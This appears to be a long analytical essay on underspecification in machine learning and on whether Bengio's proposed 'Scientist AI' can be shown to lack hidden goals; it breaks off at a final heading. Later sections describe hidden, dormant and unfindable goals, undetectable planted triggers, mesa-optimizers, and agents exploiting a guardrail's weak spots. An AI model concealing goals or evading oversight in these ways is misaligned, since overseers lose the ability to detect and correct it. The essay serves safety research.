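# Underspecification and inductive bias among equally good predictors

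## Predictors, training loss and why equal scores can hide differences

Machine learning produces a program by fitting it to examples. An engineer chooses a form for the program, usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the program answers the examples well. Very often, many settings fit the examples equally well, but the resulting programs behave differently on inputs the examples did not cover. Researchers call this underspecification.

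Underspecification matters for AI safety because two predictors with equal scores could behave differently in situations nobody tested. One such difference could be a hidden goal, meaning a preference over outcomes that the designers did not specify and that the system's stated answers do not reveal. Any argument from the training objective alone that a system has no hidden goals therefore depends on how much that objective determines about the system. Some people make this argument for the "Scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

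### The parts of a training run

A predictor is a system that takes a query and returns a probability for an answer. Given a photograph, it might return 0.97 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog". Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. The training loss is a single number that measures how far the predictor's answers are from the target on the training queries, and training lowers it. The optimum is the lowest value the loss can take, together with the answers that reach it.

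The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent, which starts from some weights and repeatedly makes the small change that would reduce the loss fastest. For large networks, engineers use a stochastic version, which estimates each change from a few randomly chosen examples. The starting weights and the order of the data are both random, and a seed, one number that the engineer gives to the random-number generator, determines both. A different seed gives a different training path, the sequence of weights that a run passes through, and usually a different end point.

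A network's weights are the numbers that compute its function, which is the complete assignment of answers to every possible query. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways*, treats a network design as a map from weights to functions and points out that different weights can produce the same function. For example, swapping two units in the middle of a network, together with all their connections, changes the weights but none of the answers. Underspecification instead concerns weights that give the same answers to the training queries but different answers to others, which can happen in any network with more weights than the data can determine. The network still answers those other queries. Miani notes that a network trained to tell cats from dogs will return an answer even for a picture of a pizza.

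### Two weights and one data point

The smallest useful example is a model with two weights that predicts a number from two inputs by the rule w1·x1 + w2·x2. A full predictor would return a probability, but using a plain number keeps the arithmetic short. The training data consist of one point, x = (1, 1) with y = 2. With squared error, the training loss is (w1 + w2 − 2)², which is zero for every pair of weights that adds up to 2, such as (1, 1), (2, 0) or (100, −98). Plotted in the plane, these pairs form a straight line.

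Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because the slope of the loss is 2(w1 + w2 − 2) with respect to both w1 and w2. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), and converge to (1, 1). Starting from (3, 0), the sum is too large by 1, so each weight falls by 0.5 in total and they converge to (2.5, −0.5). Both end points have zero loss, but on the query (1, −1) the first predictor outputs 0 and the second outputs 3.

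The answer to (1, −1) is w1 − w2. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so w1 − w2 stays the same throughout training. The second predictor's answer of 3 therefore comes entirely from its starting weights.

| Query | Run from (0, 0) | Run from (3, 0) | Bayesian mean | Bayesian variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training point | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
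| (1, 0.9) | 1.9 | 2.05 | 1.9 | 0.005 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

All zero-loss predictors agree on some queries outside the training data. For example, they all answer 4 to (2, 2), because that query is the training point doubled. The two predictors' disagreement grows as a query moves in the one direction the training data doesn't cover. They disagree only slightly on queries near the training point, such as (1, 0.9), so they would score nearly the same on a test made up of such queries.

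The same holds for more than two weights. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that, for linear models with fewer data points than weights, whenever gradient descent reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss weights closest to its starting weights, whatever the step size. In the two-weight example, (2.5, −0.5) is the point on the line nearest to (3, 0). They also note that the set of zero-loss weights is the same for every loss function that has a single finite best answer for each data point, so replacing squared error with another such loss would leave the whole line unchanged.

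Inductive bias is whatever makes a training procedure favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. One source is the starting weights, and another is how the program stores its weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, demonstrates the second with a small change to linear models of this kind. The program stores each weight as a square, w = v², and runs gradient descent on v. A weight now moves in proportion to its own size, so a weight that starts at zero stays there. In the two-weight example, the run from (3, 0) then ends at (2, 0) and answers 2 to the query (1, −1). This is the third run to reach zero loss, and each gives a different answer. Zhao cautions that a procedure that favours some solutions need not favour good ones.

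A Bayesian starts from a prior (probabilities assigned before seeing any data), updates it by Bayes' rule, and does not have to choose a single point on the line. Suppose the prior treats the two weights as independent, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then the sum and the difference of the weights are also independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 2. The data point fixes the sum at 2 and carries no information about the difference. So the posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data, gives an answer of exactly 2 at the training point and an answer with mean 0 and variance 2 at (1, −1), where the variance reflects the remaining uncertainty. A single training run instead yields a point estimate, one setting of the weights used in place of a distribution over settings. Its output doesn't show that the data support its answer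 of 2 at the training point but not its answer of 0 or 3 at (1, −1).

*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) draws on a result by Matthews and colleagues that links gradient descent exactly to Bayesian inference for linear regression with no noise and more weights than data. If the starting weights are drawn at random from the prior and gradient descent runs to convergence, the final weights are a random draw from the posterior. In the two-weight case, the difference between the starting weights has variance 2, and every run preserves that difference. Training with a thousand seeds would therefore show the full spread of Bayesian answers to (1, −1), while a single run gives one draw and no measure of the spread. A difference of 3 or more in either direction occurs in about one in thirty draws. The equivalence holds for linear models, and nothing guarantees that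 it extends to deep networks.

### The near-optimal set

Real training runs stop a little short of the optimum, so it is useful to consider the near-optimal set, which contains all predictors whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.01 in the example, w1 + w2 can be anywhere between 1.9 and 2.1, and the line widens into a strip. Every predictor in the set is within 0.1 of the correct output on the training query, but their predictions for (1, −1) still range over all real numbers. A smaller tolerance doesn't reduce this range, because it makes the strip narrower without making it shorter.

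D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did much to establish the current use of the term "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which documented the condition in working image, language and medical systems. They call a pipeline, meaning the data, model and training procedure together, underspecified when it could return many predictors that score about equally well on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. This standard is stricter than equal training loss because it excludes predictors that have merely memorized the training data. They compare an underspecified pipeline to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, like the two-weight example. If a pipeline selects predictors only by score, they argue, it returns an arbitrary member of the near-optimal set, which may not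 be a good predictor even if the set contains one. The choice is arbitrary only with respect to the score. In the two-weight example, the starting point of the run fully determined the end point (2.5, −0.5).

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and one network for diagnosing lesions came to rely heavily on the ink. Because the ink helps predict the diagnosis in those training data, the best-scoring predictor uses it, and retraining with a new seed should reproduce the flaw. When the problem is underspecification, the flaw varies from run to run because predictors with and without it score equally well. Training several times can therefore expose underspecification but will usually miss a flaw like the reliance on ink.

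*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives an everyday example of underspecification. In photographs, birds tend to appear in natural settings and cars in cities. A network that relies on the background can therefore label the pictures about as well as one that relies on the object's shape, but it can mislabel a bird in a street. Teney and colleagues conclude that choosing between such networks requires some assumption about the task beyond their scores on familiar data.

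### Where the idea came from

Statisticians encountered this problem long before deep learning. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. The near-optimal set is therefore also called the Rashomon set. Breiman's main example was a regression limited to five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually fit to within 1% of the best. Breiman wrote out three such equations. No variable appears in all three, and only one appears in two. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, from new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

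Breiman worried about explanation, since an analyst who reports one of the equations will also report which variables matter. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the effect largely to noise in the data and warns that it may be weaker where the right answer is a definite fact about the input, as in recognizing a chair in a picture. That is a fair limit on how far conclusions from Breiman's regressions apply to modern networks. But noise is only one cause. The two-weight example has no noise, and it has infinitely many solutions solely because it has more weights than data points.

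Large networks are in the same position, as Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights still fitted the training labels perfectly, but it scored 9.78% on test pictures, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same design reached 100% on the training set and about 86% on the test set, even without any of the usual methods for preventing memorization. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to reproduce any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR10 as they prepared it, that comes to roughly 102,000 weights.

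If a network is large enough to fit arbitrary labels on the training and test pictures together, then some setting of its weights labels every training picture correctly and every test picture wrongly. Ordinary training reliably finds weights that do much better on the test pictures. Training accuracy cannot explain this difference, because it is perfect in both cases.

Many researchers say that the tie goes to the simplest function that fits. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, accept that some inductive bias must break the tie, but dispute that calling the outcome simple explains why it is good. Classical learning theory has theorems connecting simplicity with reliable prediction, but they concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for an individual model, and they stress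 that an individual model's simplicity depends on the language used to write it down. A variant of Zhao's two-weight problem shows this dependence. Suppose the only data point is x = (1, 2) with y = 1. The smallest weights that fit it, measured by the sum of their squares, are (0.2, 0.4). If each weight is instead written as the square of a stored number, and we minimize the sum of squares of the stored numbers, the weights are (0, 0.5). Both predictors fit the data equally well, and each is the simplest by its own measure, but on the query (1, −1) their outputs are −0.2 and −0.5.

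## Stating exactly what a unique optimum fixes

Yoshua Bengio proposes to remove much of this freedom by changing the target of training. In the two-weight example, two zero-loss runs output 0 and 3 at (1, −1). Suppose the query is instead whether the output at (1, −1) is greater than 1, and the target is the Bayesian posterior probability. The posterior for that output has mean 0 and variance 2, so the correct probability is about 0.24. The two trained models in effect give probabilities of 0 and 1, so both have a positive loss against this target. The data still don't determine the output, but the prior and the data together determine the correct probability.

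### The claim and its concession

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Scientist AI as two connected parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data. An inference machine, a neural network, takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. The right probability is an average of all the theories' predictions, weighting each theory by its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. The prior favours theories with short descriptions.

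For example, suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but the prior favours the first by three to one. Their posterior probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the first theory puts the chance that some action causes harm at 0.1 and the second puts it at 0.9, the right answer is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. Ordinary training, which optimises only fit, can settle on either theory and answer 0.1 or 0.9. Bengio and colleagues would instead use methods such as generative flow networks, which learn to produce each candidate theory with a probability proportional to a given score, here the prior times the fit to the data. The loss is zero only if the probabilities are exactly proportional to the scores, and since they must add up to 1, only one set of probabilities meets this condition. The training procedure can also generate its own theories and queries, so its accuracy is limited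 by computing power rather than the amount of data.

The argument that a unique optimum rules out goals depends on how goal-directedness is defined. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and they regard this preference as an arbitrary choice between a goal and its opposite. A system that steers the world through its answers needs at least two acceptable answers to choose between. At the global optimum, they argue, "the only possible output is the uniquely correct answer", so the system has no choice to make. They add that in practice the trained network "will not be a global optimum", and they call their guarantee asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit of unlimited computing power. They also rely on other safeguards, including that the system would keep no memory between queries.

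Bengio's public statements vary in how much of this concession they include. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, and told The Guardian that one can imagine machines with "no self, no goal for themselves", a quote that BGR reprinted in *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents*. In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compared the ideal predictor to the laws of physics, which have no preferences about the state of the world. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned.) He separately considered whether training could produce an agentic predictor by chance on the way to the posterior, and argued that this is very unlikely because such predictors are rare.

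According to Fortune (2026), the research had raised Bengio's optimism "by a big margin" by January 2026. Bengio gave the most careful spoken version of the claim that April, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said that the Bayesian predictor minimises the training objective globally, that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that the guarantee is a tiny probability of harm and "not 100%". The host, Rob Wiblin, notes in his episode summary that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice. The title of a LawZero press release from July, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), does not include these qualifications.

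Someone who says that a unique optimum leaves no room for hidden goals could mean any of four things:

- A network at the exact optimum gives the one right answer to every query.
- It does so even when the query supposes something impossible.
- A network close to the optimum gives nearly the right answer to every query.
- The optimum fixes the network's weights as well as its answers.

The uniqueness argument proves only the claim about the exact optimum, and the proof assumes that training gives every query some weight and that no query has an impossible premise.

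### At the exact optimum

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states the uniqueness condition formally. It treats a predictor Q as a list of numbers, one for each query in a fixed family, and writes P for the list that the posterior gives. The training loss J must satisfy J(P) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q. A predictor with zero loss therefore agrees with the posterior on every query in the family. Changing even one of its answers to favour a particular outcome would make the loss positive.

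The designers' loss has to meet this condition. In the 2026 paper, the loss is an average of the losses on individual queries, weighted by how often training samples each query. Such a loss can have a unique optimum only if every query in the family has a positive weight, because the network's answer to a query that training never samples doesn't affect the loss. In the two-weight example, the query (1, −1) had zero weight. A system that generates its own queries can in principle give all of them positive weight.

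An election forecast can be self-fulfilling. It might sway voters so strongly that either 0.6 or 0.4 would prove right if published. The 2025 paper accepts that even a pure predictor would in effect be free to choose between such forecasts. Its remedy is to ask for the probability on the supposition that the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. The 2026 paper instead has the network predict the result of publishing a particular number. "How likely is a win if we publish 0.6?" has one right answer, and so does the same question about 0.4. If several numbers would prove right once published, ordinary software outside the network picks one by explicit criteria that people can audit.

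A uniquely determined answer can still be false or harmful. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues leave aside the possibility that someone rigs the prior or the data so that honest answers lead to harm. The posterior could also give weight to theories that contain hidden agendas, although the 2025 paper argues that the prior disfavours them.

### Queries that suppose something impossible

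The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that X is true. An answer q is therefore right if q × P(X) = P(X and Y). If X is impossible, both sides are zero for every q, so 0.01 satisfies the equation as well as 0.99 does. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 paper and warn that a hidden process inside the network could use the leeway to nudge people towards dangerous outcomes. The 2026 paper accordingly defines the posterior's answer only where the premise and the data have a positive joint probability. Its condition that the loss have one optimum over all queries can then hold only if the family excludes impossible premises or the designers assign those queries an answer by convention.

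Impossible premises could come up in normal use, because one of the safeguards relies on imaginary situations. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, the 2025 paper proposes querying the network on the premise that its answer has no influence. If the data imply with certainty that operators read and act on every answer, that premise is impossible, and the safeguard would remove the only constraint on the answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose rejecting any query with an impossible premise. They would also reject queries with very improbable premises, where small numerical errors could cause a similar problem.

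This filter works at the exact optimum because "How probable is X?" is a well-defined query even when X is impossible, and the correct answer is then 0. In a real system, the filter is only as reliable as the trained network's estimate of that probability.

### Close to the optimum

Bengio and colleagues want to use the predictor as a guardrail, which blocks an action proposed by another AI system if the predicted probability of harm is too high. Suppose that for one particular action the right answer is 0.5, but the network answers 0.01 and the guardrail lets the action through. With the usual loss for probabilities, the logarithmic loss, this mistake costs

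0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.6 nats,

where a nat is the unit of this loss when the logarithms are natural ones. If the query carries one billionth of the training weight, the mistake adds about 1.6 billionths of a nat to the training loss. A test that samples queries as training does would come across this one about once in a billion draws. The network is almost exactly at the optimum, and its answer on this query is badly wrong.

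Most possible queries have a weight below one billionth. The weights add up to 1, so at most a billion queries can have a weight of one billionth or more, and far more than a billion questions of even moderate length are possible.

A low loss limits how much of the training weight can fall on queries with large errors. If the loss is ε nats above the optimum, queries with errors that add at least as much loss as this one can carry at most ε/1.6 of the weight. So the network must be roughly right on all but a small share of what training samples, but it can be wrong anywhere in that share. Bengio and colleagues agree that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on rare queries. They also require training to give queries about harm a minimum share of the weight, which means widespread errors about harm raise the loss substantially. But the minimum applies to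 these queries as a group, so a single one can still have almost no weight.

Queries that are rare in training may be common in use. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described how a separately trained agent might learn to propose actions for which the guardrail gives wrong answers. Such an agent would seek out queries that have little weight in the training loss. Bengio proposes having the network estimate its own error and refuse queries where the error is large, and training the agent together with the guardrail so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's weak spots. These remedies may well help, but neither follows from the uniqueness of the optimum.

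It is also hard to tell how close a network is to the optimum. The 2025 paper compares training to mapping all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where a whole mountain can go unnoticed unless one visits every spot. In the example with two theories, a network that never generated the second theory would answer 0.1 instead of 0.3. The measured loss would not reveal the error, because training computes the loss only on theories the system has generated. Bengio and colleagues suggest supplying every theory that human scientists have already proposed. This would prevent some omissions, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee finding better theories that nobody has thought of.

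None of these errors has to come from a goal, and most would presumably be ordinary mistakes. But the argument from uniqueness rules out goal-driven answers only by ruling out every answer except one. A predictor that is merely close to the optimum can give other answers, so the argument no longer rules out goal-driven ones.

### Answers and weights

The formal condition on J applies to lists of answers, not weights. Two networks that answer every query identically have the same loss, however different their internal computations are. The difference may be harmless, such as two swapped units. Less comfortably, one network may compute which outcomes it would prefer but never use the result in an answer. If its answers match the posterior, its loss is zero, the same as for a network without the extra computation.

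Bengio and colleagues concede that their arguments don't exclude a predictor that has worked something out in its inner layers that never appears in its answers. They also consider an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that searches for ways to achieve its own goal. They argue that such a process is dangerous only if it shows up in the system's explanations, where people could catch it, or if it moves answers about harm away from the posterior. At the exact optimum, it can't move the answer to any query that the optimum fixes, so their argument holds for those queries. A network whose loss is slightly above the minimum can deviate from the posterior, as the guardrail example showed. For such a network, they need a further argument that training is unlikely to produce a harmful pattern of deviations.

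### Safety in the limit

The 2026 paper includes an appendix that derives a safety result for a predictor that approaches the posterior. It concerns some harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. Let a(Q) be the amount by which the log-odds of that event rise when people deploy predictor Q behind its guardrail, compared with a system that withholds every answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so an increase from one in a million to two in a million is a rise of about 0.7. The designers choose the largest rise they will accept, A. If Q(t) is the predictor after t steps of training, the result is that

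a(Q(t)) → a(P) ≤ A as t grows.

The convergence on the left comes from the premise that the trained predictor approaches the posterior. The inequality on the right is itself the premise that the guardrail would be adequate if it used the posterior's probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the network converges, in the sense that the share of queries in actual use on which it errs by more than a shrinking tolerance goes to zero, but they do not prove it. A unique optimum doesn't imply this convergence. It determines where the loss is zero, but gradient descent might stall before it gets there, and a network of fixed size might be unable to represent the posterior. The derivation also needs a small technical repair. The guardrail withholds an answer when the predicted rise in risk reaches a fixed threshold, so if the true rise is exactly at the threshold, even a tiny error can reverse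 the decision. Excluding exact ties would fix this.

The guardrail's adequacy is also a substantial assumption, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. Suppose it releases a thousand answers, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.005. If these effects add up, the total rise is 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 150, even though each answer looked acceptable on its own. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume adequacy for each harmful event and each way of deploying the system. The probability of harm is also computed from the posterior, so a danger for which the data contain no evidence does not count against the system.

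Even if both premises are granted, the result describes a limit, and every real training run stops before reaching it. A sequence of predictors could be dangerous after a million steps and after a billion, and still converge to a safe one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training might pass through dangerous predictors before it reaches the posterior, so they add a bound that is meant to hold at every step. This bound relies on dangerous predictors being rare at each level of loss and on training not making them much more common. For readers who reject the assumption about training, they offer the limit result as a fallback. It doesn't need that assumption, but it gives no number of training steps that would be enough.

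## Deciding whether a goal that changes no answer counts as hidden

A hidden goal might change some answers without anyone noticing, or it might exist inside the network and change none. Even a unique optimum doesn't rule out the second kind. So anyone judging the claim about the Scientist AI has to decide beforehand whether a goal that changes no answers would refute it.

### Four cases

Suppose that a network's answer to a query x is

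p(x) + c(x) × g(x),

where p(x) is the right answer. The score g(x) concerns some outcome, for instance that a certain company wins a contract. It is +1 if a higher answer to x would help the company and −1 if a higher answer would hurt it. The factor c(x) sets how strongly the score pulls on the answer. A goal of helping the company could then take four forms:

- A silent goal has c(x) = 0 on every possible query. The network computes the score, but no answer depends on it.
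- An off-training goal has c(x) = 0 on every query that training samples and a positive c(x) on some others.
- An unfindable goal has a positive c(x) only on queries that no feasible search would turn up.
- A dormant goal changes no answer until someone reuses the weights. Reuse could mean fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, or distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first. It could also mean building a larger system that reads the numbers in the network's inner layers.

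A goal could affect only queries that contain the prime factors of a very large published number that nobody has factored. Testers could not find this goal today because they could not write such a query, but one could turn up in ordinary use once somebody factors the number. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a trigger that no efficient test will find.

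The same goal in the same network can be silent or dormant, depending on what people later do with the network. Suppose networks A and B answer every query identically. Network A computes p(x) + a, and network B computes p(x) + a + c × g(x), with a and c both at zero. An engineer then fine-tunes both on one new example, changing only a and c. The target is 0.1 above the current answer, and g(x) is +1 for this example. With squared error, gradient descent moves a to 0.1 in network A. In network B, the slope of the loss is the same for a and c, so each moves to 0.05.

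On other queries with g(x) = +1, both networks now answer 0.1 higher. On queries with g(x) = −1, network A also answers 0.1 higher, but network B's answers have not changed, so network B has raised its answers only where that helps the company. If the new example had come from a query with g(x) = −1, c would have become negative and the answers would have shifted against the company's interests. Because a silent score is already present in the network, later training can move the network's answers along it in either direction.

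Distillation can't pass on a goal that changes no answer if the student network learns only from the teacher's answers. Networks A and B would supply identical training data and, with the same seed, produce identical students. The goal could pass to the student if it also imitated the teacher's inner layers. Slight differences between two teachers' answers can also transmit traits, but then the teachers no longer give the same answers.

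### Goals as patterns in behaviour

On one view, having a goal is just behaving in a way that the goal predicts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this view its best-known form. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. His later *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. Realists compare having a belief to having a virus, which is a fact about what is inside a person, while interpretationists compare it to having style or talent, which depends on who is judging.

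Dennett's own position borrows from both. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) describes his method as assuming that a system is rational, working out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On this account, there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, but how well the method predicts its behaviour is objective.

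Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal mostly competently. They give each description a prior probability of one half, then use Bayes' rule to update on the observed behaviour. They test this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds favour "device" by more than 200 million to one. When it goes straight to the magenta balloon, they favour "agent" by about 940 to one. When it follows the walls, a simple rule for turning at walls predicts its path much better than any of the four goals, even though the movement can look goal-directed.

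The calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so a goal that changes no output doesn't affect it, and networks A and B get the same probability of being an agent. A system can also look like an agent without doing any planning internally. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which plays well even without searching ahead. Its weights are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the network can be described very briefly as "it wants to win at the game of go".

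Goals also come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better a goal predicts its behaviour than random choice does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log-probability of

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

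against ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is zero for any outcome the system cannot influence.

This measure would miss many off-training goals, because it averages over the situations in which people observe the system. Suppose the mouse moves at random except on one trial in a thousand, when a light comes on and it always goes to the cheese. Overall, it finds the cheese 50.05% of the time, and its score for wanting cheese is about 0.0000005. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different situations. They also warn that the score depends on which outcomes the tester thinks to measure. If a system has a goal that nobody thought of, its score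 may be misleadingly low. Scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little, because any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts another behavioural definition from Kenton and colleagues, on which an agent would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. This suggests asking a predictor the same question with different consequences attached. For example, one could ask for the chance of rain tomorrow, first on the premise that nobody reads the forecast, and then on the premise that a dam operator will open the gates if the forecast exceeds 0.5. The forecast has no effect on the rain, so the right answer is the same both times. A predictor with an active goal concerning the dam might change its answer, but one with a silent goal would not.

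Varying the consequences also helps to tell a goal from an ordinary error. Suppose testers find 20 untrained queries on which a predictor answers too low, and a low answer always helps the company. A goal would explain these errors, but so would a general tendency to answer low. A better test would use ten queries on which a low answer helps the company and ten on which a high one does. If the predictor errs in the company's favour on all 20, that tendency can't explain the errors, and errors in random directions would produce this pattern only about once in a million tests.

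Such tests cover only the queries that somebody tries. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on jbkjr's essay. Arguments about AI risk concern what systems will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed. A goal may have predicted a system's behaviour so far, but that doesn't explain why it should keep doing so in those circumstances. Shah concluded that the argument also needs facts about the mechanism, extrapolation from empirical trends or an analysis of inductive bias. jbkjr agreed that the stance alone is not enough, and added that a description must mirror the causes inside the system as closely as possible if it is to hold up in new situations.

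I think Shah's objection is right, and it limits how much the behavioural view helps someone judging a predictor. The view correctly classifies both off-training and unfindable goals, because a goal includes what the system would do on queries it has never received. But good behaviour on the tested queries doesn't show that either kind of goal is absent.

### Goals as internal structure

Others hold that what happens inside a system matters even when its behaviour is the same. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not. Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. It could talk like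 an ordinary person for an hour, but Block denies that it is intelligent.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami disputes the inference, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence. Block's argument is about intelligence, so applying it to goals takes a further step. Another of Block's examples is closer to the case of goals. The same movements might be a throw if one mental cause produces them and a dance to get ants off if another does. Similarly, a predictor might answer 0.01 because the evidence supports it, or because that answer is most likely to get an action approved. If 0.01 is the right answer, nobody could tell from the answer alone which reason produced it.

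*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer structurally, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running a search, so the optimizer was the person who designed it, not the cap. Training a neural network is itself a search through possible weights, and it could produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the objective of its search the mesa-objective. They stress that the whole network carries out the search, not a little agent inside it.

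Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's mesa-objective, the criterion its internal search uses, from its behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, though a trivial one. Programmers don't choose the mesa-objective directly, and it can match the training objective on familiar cases while differing elsewhere. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might competently head for the red objects instead.

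That is an off-training goal. Unlike behavioural tests, the structural view could let us predict what the agent would do in the blue-door maze before anyone built it, if we knew which objective the search used. MacDermott and colleagues agree that reverse-engineering a network might reveal its goals more reliably than their own measure, though in 2024 they thought the methods were still at an early stage. Structural evidence might also expose an unfindable goal without anyone finding the query, unless the person who planted the goal had also disguised the mechanism. However, Hubinger and colleagues admit that they do not know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

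Under the structural view, it is not entirely clear whether a silent goal counts as hidden. Network B computes a score but does not use it to choose its output. A mesa-objective, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, is a criterion for choosing between outputs, so B has none. A more troubling network would search for the answer that best serves its goal and always select the right one, perhaps because accurate predictors keep getting deployed. Its goal would determine every answer, yet the answers would be the same as those of an accurate predictor without that goal.

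I doubt that such a network's goal could leave its answer to every possible query unchanged. For some queries, a false answer would advance the goal and nobody could check it. If the search still chooses the true answer, it is hard to say what makes its criterion a goal about the world rather than accuracy. If it chooses the false answer, the goal is off-training or unfindable, and both views count it as hidden.

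### When one mechanism has several explanations

Even with full access to the weights, it may be unclear which goal a network has, or whether it has one. For example, an electronic gate might output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. Nothing in the gate itself determines whether it computes AND or OR. If high voltage stands for "true", it computes AND. If low voltage does, the output is true whenever at least one input is, so it computes OR.

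Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found similar ambiguity in trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and looked for each one in the network, more than one fitted. They suggest that an explanation can be useful without being unique if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

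This problem is especially awkward when a network predicts human affairs. To forecast a bidding contest, the network may need to represent how much a company's managers want the contract and which events would help them get it. The numbers that represent this could equal g(x) on every query. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to model other agents' planning and deception, so researchers should expect to find representations of goals inside a good predictor. Finding them wouldn't show that any of those goals are the predictor's own.

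How the rest of the network uses the numbers is better evidence. Researchers could change the score inside the network and see which answers change. If only forecasts of the managers' conduct change, the score works as a model of the managers. If answers on unrelated matters shift in the company's favour, it works as a goal. In network B, changing the score changes no answers, so there is little reason to call it a goal rather than an unused model of somebody else's goal. I am therefore reluctant to count goals that change no answer as hidden goals on structural grounds alone.

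### What Bengio and colleagues count

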